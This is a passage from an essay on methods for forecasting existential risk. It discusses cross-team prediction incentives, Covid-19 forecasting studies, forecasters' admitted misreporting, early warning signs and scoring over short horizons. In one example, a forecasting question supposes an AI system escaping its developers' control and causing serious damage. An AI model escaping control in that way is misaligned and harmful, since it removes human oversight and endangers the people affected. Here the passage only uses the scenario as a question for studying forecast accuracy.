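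Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked, asking 1,284 people online to forecast ten things about four weeks ahead, such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win it only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also graded how well people had judged their uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

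This is encouraging but doesn't settle the extinction case. The superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them had a target tied to the truth. When two teams predict each other's views on extinction, neither team's target is tied to the truth in this way.

A second study came closer. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their death toll forecasts were much too low, however. The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the actual figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021.

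The method also did not make everyone honest. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They said the difference averaged about 15%, much smaller than the jump from 5% to 30%. These were experienced forecasters with no obvious political reason to mislead anyone.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail: forecasters might expect the other team to be biased, ignore information that the other team lacks, put in little effort, or collude. Precautionary exaggeration makes the first problem serious. If everyone expects the other team to say 30% for safety's sake, everyone does best by saying 30%, including people who believe 5%. The same would happen if everyone expected a number that was too low. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records will not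 expect bias from one another. That is plausible for oil prices but less so for extinction, where superforecasters and experts each have reasons to think the other group is mistaken.

Their theory also assumes that people who study a question carefully expect to reach the same answer. The experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% suggest that this assumption fails for extinction. An expert in a mixed tournament who believes 6% might predict a median of 3% for the other team and report that. The organizer would learn what forecasters think the group believes, which is useful, but would lose some information about how much they disagree. Also asking forecasters for their own estimates would preserve that information.

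### Earlier events and shorter horizons

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose that forecasters answering a distant question also predict another team's answer and get quick feedback. They call this a "silver standard" and want people to trust it only where it helps to predict things that anyone can check.

The proposal also includes questions about early warning signs. In 2015, for example, experts chose three signs that AI might severely disrupt white-collar work by 2040. A good sign is strongly related to the distant outcome but only weakly related to the other signs, so that each adds information. Organizers can grade forecasts of these signs with an ordinary proper scoring rule, without waiting for the disaster.

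The hard part is choosing signs, other than fast AI progress, on which worried and unworried forecasters disagree. Suppose the worried group gives a 40% chance that within two years an AI system will escape its developers' control and cause serious damage, and the unworried group gives 10%. If this happens, the evidence favors the worried group by four to one, and if it doesn't, the unworried group by three to two. Several such questions could shift opinion a great deal if both groups agreed in advance that the events mattered.

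It takes many questions to build a reliable forecasting record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the research project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes about 100 to distinguish skill from luck. Large exaggerations should show up sooner. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten unrelated events and none happens, that result is about 21 times as likely if the true rate is 5% as it is if the rate is 30%. Favoring 1% over 5% with similar confidence would take 73 unrelated events, none of which happened. Scoring can therefore expose someone who routinely says 30% while believing 5%, but it is nearly useless for settling whether a rare danger has a 1% or a 5% chance.

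Forecasts over shorter horizons can be checked sooner, while there is still time to change policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect the best forecasters to be people who keep updating their views over short periods, and argue that foresight of only one to five years could still save an enormous number of lives. Shorter horizons are useful for forecasting warning signs and smaller catastrophes, but they don't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. They also miss more distant dangers. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 15 years and someone who expects it never to arrive may make identical forecasts for the next two years.

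None of these methods can overcome a strong reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who thinks that saying 30% might help prevent extinction will not give that up for a $100 prize. As in Sobel's theory of credibility, such a person could also be accurate about warning signs and inflate only the extinction estimate. A partial safeguard is to have forecasters state in advance how likely extinction would be if each warning sign did or did not appear. Their overall estimate would then have to follow from these recorded numbers, so anyone who wanted to reach 30% would have to inflate some of them too, and colleagues could ask why.
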